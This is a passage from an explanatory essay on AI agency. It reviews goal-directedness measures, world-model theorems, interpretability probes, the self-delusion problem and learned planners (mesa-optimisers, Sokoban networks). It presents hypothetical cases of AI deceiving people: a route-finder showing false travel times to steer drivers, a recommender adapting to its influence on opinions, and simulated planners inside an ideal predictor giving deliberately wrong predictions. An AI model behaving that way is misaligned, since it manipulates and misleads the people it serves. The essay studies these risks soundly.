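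An example from Kenton and his colleagues shows how easy it is to miss such an effect. Tom Everitt, a co-author, had earlier worked with other researchers on a proposal for a recommender system that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. They concluded that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and his colleagues point out that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, then a change in how people's opinions react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. The system then adapts to its own influence on people. The original diagram didn't show this because it left out the arrows between rules.

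To use the method, experimenters must be able to change each rule separately, in a way the system can learn about. The proof that the method works also assumes that every agent responds optimally. The method gives the wrong answer in some cases, such as when a human and a robot share one goal and it counts them as a single agent.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's idea and replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function *U* to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it is optimising *U*. For a single decision, they predict the choice *d* in situation *s* with

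$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

The number β represents competence. At 0, the formula predicts random choices, and as β grows, it puts more and more weight on the best option. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the β that predicts the system best and compares it with random guessing among *n* options:

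$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

In the paper's example, a mouse can tell whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's choice has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between the two options gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and a system that can't affect *U* scores 0.

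A mouse that always went away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and his colleagues note that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, and that adding a sign to the score would distinguish the two.

For the route finders, let *U* be the negative of the average trip time. On quiet roads, the accurate display also gives the shorter trips, so all three programs always make the best choice and score 0.69. Suppose instead that half the evenings are crowded, and that on those evenings the accurate display lengthens trips by as much as it shortens them on quiet ones. The steering version still scores 0.69. The forecasting version makes the best choice on quiet evenings and the worst on crowded ones, so no β predicts it better than random guessing and it scores 0. The graph version does the same if drivers would be better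 off on Road B on crowded evenings. Anyone who tested the programs only on quiet roads would conclude that all three were trying to shorten trips.

MacDermott and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a simulated grid, where a system had to reach a goal area without being blown over a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for goal-directedness when the goal area was one square, but only 16.8 when it was three. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies succeed. When the researchers used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed above 32, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that behavior better.

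Two requirements limit what we can learn about a pure function from the measure. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, because a log of past behaviour isn't enough. They must also choose which outcomes to consider. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if the outcome is its own output, since we can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. We would therefore learn very little by scoring a language model on the text it writes. But if researchers leave out the outcome that a system is steering, its score may be misleadingly low. A low score is only a lack of evidence for a goal, and it would not show that the forecasting version was safe, let alone that a large network was.

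### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue the goal. They then argue that we can't establish any of the four without a prior commitment:

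- *Boundary.* A person feeling the way with a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick. For a learning system that uses a neural network, we could include the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy may change with the choice.
- *Source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. Kenton and his colleagues can tell such cases apart only after choosing the variables of their causal model, and they acknowledge that a different choice can give a different answer.
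- *Goal.* We could say that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing people that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour at all. We need some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to rule these goals out.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so we can call it adaptive. It also always gives the same output for the same input, so we can call it fixed.

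The point about adaptation applies to pure functions. The steering version changes its display when the traffic changes, but it always uses the same rule to produce the display. People who argue over whether "a mere function" can adapt may be describing the same behaviour in two ways.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say that they have not given a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a frame. Their examples show convincingly that a frame is necessary, but not that all frames are equally good. Although they call the choices arbitrary, they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a reason to prefer one frame. Speed also depends on the frame of reference, yet observers in every frame agree on whether two cars collided. Similarly, whether we call a program an agent doesn't affect whether it would show a false travel time if that shortened trips.

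Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and anthropology to argue for a more radical position. They see agency as something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a property of an individual system, so it makes no sense to say that a model has more or less of it. They add that companies may find it convenient to call their products agents, because this moves the blame for harm from the company to the product. The warning about responsibility is reasonable, but their view is less helpful for predicting what a system will do, since the steering version's figure for Road A would be three minutes too high whatever anyone thought of the program.

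### A table that copies an agent

Suppose the traffic office runs the steering version once for every possible input and stores the answers in a table. If the input is the hour, whether it is raining, and the traffic on each of the two roads on a scale of 100 levels, the table has 24 × 2 × 100 × 100 = 480,000 rows. A new program looks up the row for the current input and displays the answer. It only maps inputs to outputs, with no model of drivers and no comparisons between options, yet it always shows what the steering version would show. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary lookup table to argue that behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine is intelligent, and the same reasoning applies to agency.

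The formulas for the agent-or-device comparison and for MEG use only inputs, outputs and results, so they must give the table the same score as the original. Changing the consequences may not distinguish the two programs either. If the input includes a log of how drivers reacted, a complete table has rows for logs in which drivers grew suspicious, and it changes its display just as the original does. As with chess, such a table would soon be too large to store. The commenter's definition does distinguish the programs, because it concerns what happens inside them. The steering version treats the display as a free parameter and compares the results of different displays, while the table contains no such comparison.

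Planning still happened when the office ran a planner to fill in the table's rows. Similarly, the responses of Yudkowsky's cat come from past successes and failures, even if it isn't searching when it pounces. An inspector who found only a table could conclude that the program doesn't plan, but someone might still have chosen its answers for their effects.

*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, a LessWrong essay, disputes claims such as "the machine isn't planning, it's just looking things up". It argues that if any machine that does one task can easily be used to do the other, and vice versa, then it is meaningless to ask which task a machine is "really" doing. On this view, saying that Google Maps finds the shortest route only means that someone can use it to find that route. By this standard, the table chooses displays as much as the steering version does.

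Commenters replied that we often care about a machine's outputs because of what they imply about how it works inside. People once expected a machine that could play chess to be good at strategy in general, but chess programs turned out to be good only at chess. Another commenter pointed out that two tasks rarely match exactly, and that the differences matter most when the situation is unfamiliar or the stakes are high.

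The route finder example supports the commenters' view. If the town opens a third road, engineers can add it to the steering version's model and the program will plan for three roads, but the table has no rows for the new road. If the office decides to save fuel instead of time, the engineers can change the criterion in the steering version, but they would have to recompute all 480,000 answers for the table. Looking inside the program helps predict what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried, which are the cases that worry people about advanced AI. It doesn't change what a driver should expect for inputs that the table covers.

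Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, considers a system's history instead. He argues that an agent must control its actions and can acquire control only by learning, because otherwise the mechanism behind the actions belongs to the system's designers. His example is a simple learning program that has to block an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to learn what the arrows mean. Learning requires depending on past experience, but Räz says this dependence isn't enough for control.

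The steering version fails this condition if engineers wrote all of its rules, even though it reads a log of past trips. The table fails too. The shop's pricing program meets the condition because it learns from its takings, even though it doesn't estimate what a given price would earn. The commenter's definition gives the opposite result for both the steering version and the pricing program. Learning may matter for deciding whether a system is responsible for what it does, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the system is, because a planner can mislead people without having learned anything.

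The table below shows the results of applying the tests to the programs, not their makers, on a mix of quiet and crowded evenings. The results assume that the steering version's input shows how drivers reacted to earlier displays, and that the copied table covers every such input.

| Test | Graph version | Forecasting version | Steering version | Table copied from the steering version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
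| Dennett: does treating it as an agent help us predict it? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device? | device | device | agent | agent |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its outputs had different effects? | no | no | yes | yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues: score for shortening trips | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Räz: did it acquire its control by learning? | no | no | no | no |
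| The commenter: does it choose its output by comparing predicted results? | no | no | yes | no |

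## Whether capable systems can do without a model of time and causes

A calculator has no model of time or causes, and nobody worries that it might be an agent. The claim that lacking such a model makes a system non-agentic is interesting only if such a system could also do difficult, useful work.

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without building a representation of its surroundings. People who disagreed often cited the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 as proof that any good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem only shows, under strong assumptions, that a controller which makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic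 rule, which could be to take the same action in every situation. Two newer theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind have stronger conclusions.

### Good decisions in changed circumstances

In a rainy town, umbrellas and slow traffic go together because rain causes both. A program that had learned only this correlation could predict slow traffic by counting umbrellas. If a shop gave away umbrellas on a dry day, the program would wrongly predict slow traffic and misroute drivers. Telling it about the giveaway would help only if it somehow represented that umbrellas don't cause rain.

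Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their environment is a set of variables connected by causes. A system makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. The researchers then change the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, or by choosing at random between several such changes. They tell the system what has changed, and it must decide well without further training. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

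- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter for the score.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The system makes the best decision after every such change, to any of the variables.

For almost all environments of this kind, the system's decisions are then enough to work out the complete causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the score.

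The method is to find the point at which a decision changes. Suppose Road A always takes 23 minutes, while Road B takes 21 minutes when it is dry and 29 when it is wet. A program that can't observe the weather advises a single driver, whose trip doesn't affect traffic. If *w* is the chance that the road is wet, Road B takes 21 + 8*w* minutes on average, so the best advice is B when *w* is below 0.25 and A when it is above.

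Now we tell the program that a water cart will soak the road with probability *q*, and that otherwise the weather will take its course. If *p* is the chance of rain, then

$$w = q + (1-q)\,p$$

We raise *q* from zero until the advice flips from B to A. If it flips at *q* = 1/6, then *p* = (0.25 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6) = 0.1. The program has never displayed a chance of rain, but we can work out from its advice that the chance is 10%. Richens and Everitt use similar mixtures of changes to find out which variables affect which.

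If the decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

The system in this theorem is a rule that takes an observation and a description of the change and returns a decision. This rule can be a pure function that keeps no state, so a system that only maps inputs to outputs can still need a causal model. Many prediction tasks also meet the first assumption, since forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains. A predictor that stays accurate after every possible change would therefore need a causal model too.

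No real system handles every possible change. Richens and Everitt expect a system that handles fewer changes to contain part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't determine how much. They also expected the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) does this.

### Recovering a model from choices alone

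The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can fully observe them and has at least two actions to choose from. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals.

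Richens and colleagues define an agent as a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. They assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. They assume nothing about its internal workings or training.

A world model, for this theorem, is a set of estimates of *P*_ss′(*a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The theorem says that the agent's rule determines such estimates, with an error of at most

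$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how to extract a probability from a rule for acting, imagine a robot at the foot of a slippery ramp. Each attempt to climb succeeds with an unknown probability *p*, and the robot can always return to try again. We offer it a choice of two goals for ten attempts: succeed at most *r* times, or succeed more than *r* times. For simplicity, it must turn left before pursuing the first goal and right before pursuing the second.

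The robot turns right when *r* is small, because "more than *r*" is then the better bet, and left when *r* is large. If *p* is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an ideal robot switches at *r* = 7. The switch happens at the median number of successes, which is about *p*(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of attempts. A switch at seven therefore puts *p* between roughly 7/11 and 8/11, or 0.64 and 0.73. With 100 attempts and a switch at 70, the range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.70. We don't have to open the robot or watch it climb, because its first turn shows which bet it chose. Repeating the procedure for other states and actions gives the rest of the model.

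The bound also covers agents that are far from ideal. For a transition with probability 0.7 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. Even an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as possible must encode this probability to within about 0.02 if its guarantee covers goals of depth 10,001. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to the true probability. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101 could be off by nearly 0.005, almost five times the true value. So a very competent agent can still encode almost nothing useful about an unusual accident.

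Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that competence on average may be enough for the procedure to work, although the environment was tiny.

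### What the theorems leave out

The 2025 theorem does not apply to agents with one-step goals. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic and prove that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from an ideal myopic agent's choices. Suppose button A is more likely than button B to light a lamp. An agent that wants the lamp lit immediately presses A, whether the chances are 60% and 50% or 99% and 1%, because it only needs to know which button is better. A system that developers judge on each answer separately may therefore have less need for a model, although it could still learn one.

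The theorem also doesn't cover systems that only predict, since they pursue no goals. But a system that accurately predicts the next state from the current state and an action is itself a world model in the theorem's sense. Designers of systems like Scientist AI want such a model.

A predictor that only has to be accurate on familiar kinds of data can lack causal knowledge. Someone who knows how often rain and umbrellas occur together can predict either from the other without knowing which causes which, because the same frequencies fit both causal directions. Richens and colleagues show, by comparing their theorem with the earlier one, that even agents that can pursue any new goal don't need to know which of two variables at the same moment causes the other. Adapting to changed circumstances requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

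Both theorems are about the information in a system's choices, and neither shows that the system uses that information to plan. The robot procedure would recover the same transition probabilities from a lookup table copied from the agent, even though the table doesn't compare outcomes. In the key and door example, the model was in the encoder's rules, not in the solver. The theorems imply that a complete system that acts competently must contain the model, but they don't show which component holds it.

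The theorems also cover only the environment where the goals lie. An agent that can achieve any long goal on a chessboard must encode how the pieces move, but it doesn't have to encode that people play chess. So the theorems don't rule out powerful systems that, like chess engines, have no model of the wider world.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment. Because general agents are better at some tasks than others, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees for one transition at a time. Under this approach, an agent could have an accurate model of some parts of its environment and a poor model of others.

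The term "world model" is also unsettled. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use it for predictors of how an environment changes, learned simulators, and systems that generate future observations and actions together. Someone who denies that a language model has a world model should say which of these it lacks.

### Dates and places inside language models

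The theorems don't establish what a language model trained to predict text contains, so researchers have looked inside such models. In an early study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark searched for places and dates in Llama-2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models tens of thousands of short texts, including city names, names of historical figures, song titles and newspaper headlines, and recorded the network's internal activity at the end of each. They then fitted a linear probe, which uses weighted sums of the recorded numbers to estimate a latitude and longitude or a date.

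The table shows how well the probes for the largest model predicted names they had not been fitted to. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | What the probe predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 |
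| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.89 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.75 |

Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network barely helped, which suggests that the information was already in a simple form. Larger models also did better than smaller ones.

A probe can mislead because it is fitted using the right answers. The network might represent only which country a city is in, and the probe might learn where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes with whole countries or centuries left out. When a country was left out, the average error for its places rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure of misplacement where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes tended to put such countries in the right position relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. For historical figures from a missing century,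 the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. So there was stronger evidence that the model had an ordered timeline of history than that it had an accurate map.

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model used the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons that tracked place and time, and intervened on them to test whether they mattered. They said that coordinates and dates are only ingredients of a causal world model. A printed chronology also contains dates in the right order, but nobody could use it to work out what would have happened if a battle had gone the other way.

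An experiment on the board game Othello came closer to showing a system using an internal model. Richens and Everitt describe how Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves, to predict legal moves, and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the language model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

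These results are enough to reject the general claim that a system trained to predict text represents neither time nor a world. The models tested were also much weaker than those of 2026. The results leave open how much such a system can learn about causes without ever acting.

### Dummett's intelligent trees

Philosophers have asked a similar question about minds. In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) imagined intelligent trees that could observe the world but not intervene in it. He thought they would still discover that causes have a direction in time.

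To argue for this, he imagined the trees watching a world like ours in which events happen in reverse order. He included only plants and inanimate objects, because human intention and memory are hard to describe in such a world. In a pond there, ripples start at the banks, close in on a single point and throw a stone into the air. To explain this by earlier events, the trees would have to suppose an astonishing coincidence, in which water all around the pond happened to move at just the right moment. They need no such coincidence if they explain the ripples by the stone, which was at the centre *afterwards*. So trees in the reversed world would look for explanations in later events, while trees in our world would look in earlier ones, and neither group would need to act to notice the difference.

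The philosopher Huw Price defended a different view with Peter Menzies in 1993. In *The Practical arrow*, Price recalls their argument that people both observe the world and intervene in it as agents. On their account, we explain the concept of a cause by our experience as agents, much as we explain the concept of red by how things look to us. Saying that one event causes another roughly means that an agent could bring about the second by bringing about the first. Dummett's trees could find some explanations neater than others, but they would lack this idea of using one thing to get another. Price also allows there that causal thinking might not depend on agency, and he takes up the trees as the case for that possibility.

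The two views are compatible if we distinguish the direction of explanation from the concept of a means to an end. An observer can find the direction in patterns like the ripples. It is less clear that an observer could work out what each possible intervention would do in a complicated world.

Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023), in *Stepping down from mere appearance*, reached a similar conclusion from a physical model of a learning agent. Their agent has parts that act on the world, sensors, and a learning machine that predicts what the sensors will register after each action. It labels every sensation with the action that goes with it. This puts events in order and acts as an internal clock, so the agent needs no separate clock for time in the outside world. They thought an agent that only watched might conceivably still build a causal model if it could tell which events coincided and which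 came first. They did not claim to have shown this, and they expected it to be exceedingly difficult in a complex environment.

A language model has one advantage over the trees because it is trained on reports written by people who act. From gardeners' notebooks, for example, it can learn what happens when someone waters a dry bed, even though it has never watered one. But these records can also mislead a system that starts to produce its own text.

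### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, used a simple game to illustrate the problem. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. An expert knows which box holds it and always names that box. A model learns to predict the expert's words from records of many games, in which those words are the only evidence of where the prize was.

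If the model watches the expert say "A", it should conclude that the prize is in box A:

$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid \text{"A"}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1$$

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives "A" and "B" a probability of 0.5 each, and a random draw picks "A". If the model then treats this "A" as it would treat the expert's, its probability that the prize is in box A rises from 0.5 to 1. It would have become just as certain about box B if the draw had picked "B".

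Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's word was evidence because the location of the prize caused it, but nothing connects the model's random word to the location. In Pearl's notation, the right probability is

$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{"A"})) = P(\text{prize in A}) = 0.5$$

The model should treat its own outputs as interventions and everything from outside as observations. It can then learn from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

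The mistake can outweigh evidence that points the other way. In a second example, a player repeatedly chooses one of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. That result should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%. Each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds for it over any given rival, so the model can become more confident that machine 3 is the best as it keeps losing.

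Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and on the wrong one in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines and ended up mostly choosing the best one in all three runs.

They proposed training models to avoid the error with a method they called counterfactual teaching. The model first gives a probability for each possible action and picks one at random. An expert who knows the hidden facts then says what they would have done. Training rewards the model for having given the expert's action a high probability, but the game continues from the action the model picked. Over many games, the model can learn that its own earlier actions are not evidence about the hidden facts.

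This requires an expert who can respond while the model trains. A fixed collection of records is generally not enough. If the recorded expert said "A" and the model outputs "B", the rest of the record doesn't show what would have happened next. A record in which the expert said "B" doesn't help, because the prize was elsewhere in that game. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered training from records alone an open problem.

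They also explained that the problem is small when the conversation or the surroundings already reveal the hidden facts, because the model's own words then add little false evidence. The danger is greatest when the model has to guess. For example, an imagined restaurant assistant might invent a menu and then treat it as information about the kitchen.

A model that makes this mistake lacks a causal model of its own outputs. It can still be harmful, since it can give false answers with great confidence. It may also contain a great deal of information about other causes, such as how rain affects roads. Correcting the mistake is a problem for Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, because a model can avoid the delusion only if it treats its own outputs differently from everyone else's. This is a small step towards the special category for its own actions that Byrnes wanted to leave out, though it is much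 less than predicting how people will respond to those outputs.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Experiments can partly answer whether a system can learn to investigate causes from records alone. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks purely by imitation and let them act only when tested.

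Their simplest environment had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in each episode. The learner could first intervene five times, once for each variable, and see what changed. It then had to make a specified variable as large as possible. During training it only imitated an expert, who intervened on every variable in turn and used the results to choose the best final action.

The researchers trained the learner on the expert's records, leaving out every case in which D influenced E, directly or through other variables. In the tests, D did influence E, and in the hardest ones the learner had to change D to do best. It still earned close to the highest possible reward.

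The learner could also have earned some reward with simpler strategies, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value, choosing the variable that had produced the biggest change, or relying on correlations. Lampinen and colleagues found that its actions matched the best causal strategy significantly more closely than these simpler ones. In another experiment, a cue marked the five of ten variables that mattered. The learner intervened on the right five even for combinations it had never seen marked in training.

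This is consistent with the delusion problem because the two experts know different things. In the box game, the expert's choice reveals a fact that the model can't see. In Lampinen's environment, the expert doesn't know the causal links at the start and runs the same kind of experiment whatever they are. Its final choice depends on the results, which the learner can also see. So when the learner takes over, its own actions give it little false evidence. Lampinen and colleagues say their work shows some of the cases in which records are enough, and they agree that hidden common causes remain a problem in others.

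They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next word. The task described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. An object earned a reward if it was unique in one of these features, but the model wasn't told which. It could propose changes to the objects to find out which feature mattered, and then had to choose an object. In the prompt's four worked examples, the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. In the test, it was the third.

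Chinchilla could solve the new cases only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers selected the examples by how well they worked on the first two features, and tried only three prompts per condition. The result therefore shows what the model could do with good prompts rather than how it would usually behave.

Lampinen and colleagues used these results to answer Pearl's argument that systems which learn only from observed data can't reason about interventions. Scientific papers describe interventions and their results, which remain evidence about causes even for someone who only reads about them. The internet is full of such reports, including accounts of fixing faulty programs, often with explanations of why a change worked. This doesn't refute Pearl's mathematics, since the causal information still comes from somebody's interventions, but training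 a system only on text does not keep causal knowledge out of it.

The causal systems in these experiments were small and had no loops, and the designers gave each learner exactly the inputs and actions it needed. The learners also had to intervene during the test, not just watch, to discover new causal links. Passive training can therefore teach a system how to find out what causes what, but the system won't know the particular causes until it acts or reads about someone who did.

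## Whether planning appears in networks built without a planner

Nobody decides whether a trained neural network will include a search over possible actions. One commenter in the LessWrong threads about tool AI argued that a planning module does not arise "magically" in an AI that lacks one, which is true of programs that engineers write by hand but may not be true of trained networks. A learned planner is a planning process that training produces in a network whose designers did not build one in. Theorists have tried to work out when training would produce a learned planner, and since 2019 researchers have looked for learned planners in networks that play games and write verse.

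### When training favours a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches for network parameters that reduce the error. If the network it finds also runs such a search, the paper calls it a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below".

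Their main argument concerns where the work of selection happens. Performing well in any environment means picking good behaviour out of a huge number of possibilities, and we can measure this selection in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. Training can do the selecting in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. Or it can build a search that does the selecting once the network meets a particular situation. Suppose training has *P* bits of selection to spend, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation that each need completely different behaviour. A search that supplies *x* bits costs *f*(*x*) bits to build, and training spreads whatever remains over the *N* situations. The best amount of search is then

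$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\ \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

For example, suppose *P* is 10,000 and a search that supplies *x* bits uses up *x*² of it. With two kinds of situation, the best *x* is 1, and stored rules supply nearly all the bits. With 200 kinds, the best *x* is 100, which uses up all of *P*. The search then supplies 100 bits in every situation, whereas stored rules alone would have supplied 50. The example shows why a greater variety of situations favours search, though Hubinger and his co-authors call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

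They add that a search can be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits than a list of every turn through a long maze. Training that favours short solutions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

Other considerations make planning less likely to appear. Simple rules are enough for some tasks, such as noughts and crosses. Training usually improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm whose parts are useless until they are all in place. Pressure to answer quickly favours stored rules over search. Memory between steps makes search easier to learn because it gives the network more time to finish, so a pure function that keeps no state is less likely to learn it. However, a network trained on human writing may need to model people who plan, and it could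 reuse that machinery to do its own planning.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that planners could influence even an ideal predictor. Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor in this argument, gives more weight to shorter programs that fit the data. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those universes and realise that a predictor elsewhere relies on programs like theirs. They could make their universe's output match the data for a long time, then change it at a point where a wrong prediction would serve their ends. If this program is shorter than a direct description of the data's source, the predictor will give it more weight, even though neither the predictor nor its makers want anything. The main reply is that real predictors have limited computing power. Simulating a universe until it produces intelligent life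 would take far more computation than predicting the data by ordinary means, so training could not find or run such a program. This reply doesn't refute the argument about the ideal predictor, and it doesn't apply to planners that need much less computation, such as a model of one person deciding what to write next.

In 2019 Hubinger and his co-authors discussed learned optimisers in theory, without giving examples. They expected such optimisers to appear mainly in more advanced systems, and noted that nobody had a precise general test for one.

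### Boxes on a grid

The earliest of the experiments used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner may make the level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, using only rewards. They gave the networks no rules of the game, no model of what moves do and no search procedure. Their best design had three layers, ran through them three times before each move, and carried its memory from one move to the next.

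After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. A more ordinary image-processing network solved 96%, and a design with built-in simulation of the future solved 84%. The best network also solved considerably more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move, as we would expect if it were planning. But Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, so a good set of rules of thumb could also explain their results.

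Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. For each square of the grid, they fitted linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes' input was the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for that square.

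These probes did far better than probes that saw only the puzzle. When the researchers drew the predictions on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a promising path, then replaced it when it turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the network was still improving its plan.

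Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affected what the network did by changing them. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then altered its internal activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the next direction to take. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with those from adding random patterns of similar size.

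| Layer they altered | Walked the long path | Same, with random patterns | Pushed the box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random patterns varied widely between attempts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, especially for box pushing in the first layer. But the third-layer results leave little doubt that the network's representation of its future moves controlled what it did many moves later.

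Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. The network stores future moves in particular channels of its memory. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a path one square at a time. At an obstacle, the network backtracks by producing negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.

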